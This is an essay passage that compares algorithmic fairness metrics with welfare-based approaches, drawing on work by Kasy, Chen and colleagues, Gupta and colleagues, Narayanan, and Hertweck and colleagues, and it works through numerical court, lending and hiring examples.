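The economist Maximilian Kasy would rather measure welfare than parity. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), he argues that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests. In one example, a company promotes the employees whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. It passes over Lakisha, who is Black, after predicting that she is more likely than her colleagues to have children, which might make her less available outside regular hours. An economist in the example concludes that the system isn't discriminatory because it maximizes profits as intended.

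The argument works best against predictive parity. Kasy calls this metric "balance for the positive class", but Kleinberg and colleagues use that name for a metric conditioned on the outcome. If a company's minority hires perform better than its white hires, it could probably earn more by hiring more minority applicants, so Becker's outcome test is a test for lost profits. Equalized odds is harder to see as a defense of profits, since it cost lenders about a fifth of their profits in Hardt and colleagues' simulation.

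Kasy replies with a theorem that both kinds of metric are close to satisfied whenever profits are close to their maximum. But that maximum is the profit of an employer who knows in advance how productive every applicant will be. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the theorem limits the first court's gap in false positive rates to 6.5 times its overall error rate. The error rate is 20%, so the limit is 130 percentage points, which is more than the largest possible gap of 100. The theorem would guarantee a gap of 5 points or less only if the court were right more than 99% of the time.

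With less information, infra-marginality is a problem again. In one of Kasy's examples, police search every car that has more than a 50% chance of containing drugs, yet they find drugs in every search of one group and in only 75% of searches of the other. The theorem shows that near-perfect prediction removes the conflict, but not that ordinary profit-seeking does.

Kasy's proposal doesn't depend on the theorem. He wants researchers to estimate how a decision changes each person's welfare, then add up those changes, giving more weight to people who are worse off. Lakisha's expected contribution to profits would no longer settle the matter, and the analyst would ask what a promotion would do for her income and status. Records of past algorithmic decisions can help with the estimates, but only if similar people sometimes received different decisions, which a strict cut-off prevents.

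*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a reason to look at consequences directly. In its college admissions example, following several popular definitions of fairness produces a less diverse and less academically prepared student body than a policy designed around those two goals would.

Kasy acknowledges that his approach requires someone to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it, how much weight each person gets and whether to give any weight to profits. His basic formula also assumes that a decision about one person doesn't affect anyone else. That is a serious limitation for courts, because a mistaken release mostly harms people other than the defendant.

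### From a welfare function to a metric

Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask whether maximizing welfare would lead to any of the standard metrics. They use a formula called *alpha fairness*. If person *i* has welfare *u*ᵢ, which must be positive, total social welfare is

1/(1 − α) × the sum of *u*ᵢ^(1 − α)

or the sum of log *u*ᵢ when α = 1. At α = 0, this simply adds up everyone's welfare. Higher values give more priority to people who are badly off.

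Suppose a program has one place and two applicants. The first has a welfare of 1 and would gain 1 from the place. The second has a welfare of 2 and would gain 1.5. At α = 0, the place goes to the second applicant, who gains more. At α = 1, it goes to the first, because raising welfare from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the total, while raising it from 2 to 3.5 adds 0.56.

Chen and colleagues apply this to a disadvantaged group and everyone else. They assume that qualified people gain more from selection, and that each group's members are selected in order of how much they gain. In their main example, 50% of the disadvantaged group and 65% of the others are qualified, or 60% overall. What each metric requires then depends on the number of places (their "equalized odds" covers only true positive rates):

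| Share of everyone selected | Equal true positive rates | Equal positive predictive values |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | select 21% of the disadvantaged group and 27% of the others | holds if everyone selected is qualified |
| 60% | select exactly the qualified people | select exactly the qualified people |
| 80% | holds if every qualified person is selected | select 67% of the disadvantaged group and 87% of the others |

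They conclude that equal true positive rates can be a useful standard when places are scarce, though this standard often requires less for the disadvantaged group than the formula would with a common choice of α. At α = 1, the formula typically favors selecting a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of the others. The formula also never selects people whom selection would harm, such as borrowers who would lose their homes, whereas a parity metric sometimes requires selecting them.

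They find little use for predictive parity, because it constrains a decision-maker only when more people are selected than are qualified. Parole is a possible exception. This conclusion relies heavily on assuming that, within each group, qualified people are selected before unqualified ones. A real lender doesn't know who will repay, so it makes some bad loans even when it has far fewer loans to give than good applicants. The first court detained exactly as many people in A as would have been rearrested, yet a fifth of those detentions were mistakes. The result therefore has little bearing on predictive parity under uncertainty, where the metrics conflict.

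### Whose costs go into the total?

In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) argue against judging fairness by predictions alone. They separate the interests of the decision-maker, the people affected and a social planner. The planner evaluates each policy by the average benefit to each group. An egalitarian planner wants those averages to be equal, while a Rawlsian planner wants the lowest average to be as high as possible.

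With the German loan records, a lender using a different policy for each group could satisfy the Rawlsian planner and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. Eliminating inequality to satisfy the egalitarian planner would leave it with less than 75%. Gupta and colleagues want the people involved to see the trade-offs before committing to a policy, but don't say which planner is right. They also note that some ways of valuing the results lead back to the familiar metrics.

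Because the planner averages over everyone in a group, nobody has to choose between people who share an outcome and people who share a decision. But somebody has to decide what counts as a cost. In the first court example, that decision determines which group is worse off:

| What counts as a cost | Average cost in A | Average cost in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit for each needless detention | 0.10 | 0.16 |
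| 1 unit for each detention, needless or not | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1 unit for each needless detention, and 2 units to a victim in the same group for each released person who is rearrested | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The court makes the same decisions in every row. A planner who counts only needless detentions would try to help B, while one who also counts justified detentions, or harm to victims, would try to help A. A welfare calculation makes these judgments explicit and can include victims, whom the standard metrics leave out. A defendant jailed needlessly could still object that a gain in total welfare doesn't justify their detention.

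### Looking beyond the algorithm

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the officials, the rules and the chance to appeal. On this view, an algorithm's statistics are at best a sign that something in that system may be wrong.

Several of his examples involve harms that neither kind of metric would detect. One hiring tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the same video. Such a tool could pass a bias audit and still be demeaning to everyone who has to perform for it. In the Netherlands, an automated system accused people of welfare fraud without giving them a proper chance to appeal, and the scandal led the government to resign. In Kentucky, risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants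 because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

The Kentucky case is a good reason to audit what judges do instead of what a tool recommends. Comparing groups is still useful, since researchers needed a comparison to discover the problem. An auditor could calculate either kind of metric from the judges' decisions, so they would still have to choose whether the denominator is people who share an outcome or people who share a decision.

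Narayanan also describes research by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If this is right, the most important change is to detain far fewer people, and the choice of metric matters much less. The method is clever because each respondent imagines suffering both harms, but in reality different people suffer them, and a future victim may not accept the average respondent's answer.

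Narayanan looks to democratic politics to settle the remaining disagreements. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighborhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery, and he doubts that scholars can determine how much of that gap the company should fix. He thinks automation makes such questions harder to avoid because a developer has to give an algorithm explicit goals, whereas officials can often agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. On this view, choosing between the metrics is part of a larger public decision.

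Green and Hu (2018) similarly object that calling an incompatibility of statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). They are right that the impossibility theorems don't show fairness to be impossible, because a county could reform its bail system or a lender could collect better data. But the statistics describe decisions about real people. In Broward County, equalizing false positive rates while detaining the same number of people would have meant jailing about 140 white defendants in place of higher-risk Black defendants. The court has to decide whether to do that until a reform makes the decision unnecessary.

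### Sharing out the departures from an ideal

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi keep group comparisons but give them a smaller role. Theories of justice are usually about how benefits should be distributed among individuals. No real system does this perfectly, so an auditor should ask how far the results are from the ideal and whether the departures fall unfairly on some groups. They argue that group fairness metrics address only the second question.

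Two of their examples show why both questions matter. In the first, all the students in a class deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone from one small group. The grades are close to ideal overall, but all the mistakes fall on that group. In the second, a bank clerk decides every loan by tossing a coin. No group is at a disadvantage, but people who deserve loans often don't get them.

The answer to the second question depends on the ideal. If the ideal is that everyone should have enough medicine to recover, the auditor compares the share of each group that has too little. If the ideal is that the worst-off people should do as well as possible, the auditor might check whether one group is overrepresented among the worst-off 5%. Hertweck and colleagues say that when the answers to the two questions support different policies, balancing them is a moral decision.

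This explains what is wrong with levelling down, which makes the departures more equal by moving everyone further from the ideal. But the choice of ideal settles much of the dispute about metrics. Suppose the ideal is to detain exactly the people who would be rearrested. The first court departs from it for 200 of the 1,000 people in each group, so the groups look equal. If only needless detentions count as departures, the rates are 10% of A and 16% of B. If the auditor compares only people who deserve release under this ideal, 20% are needlessly detained in each group, which is the false positive rate.

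Now suppose the ideal is to detain everyone whose risk is at least 50%. The court with two levels of risk meets this ideal, so there are no departures from it to divide between the groups and the auditor can stop, even though the false positive rates are 33% and 11%. Someone who believes that every harmless defendant deserves release would reject that ideal and count 240 departures from their own in A and 80 in B.
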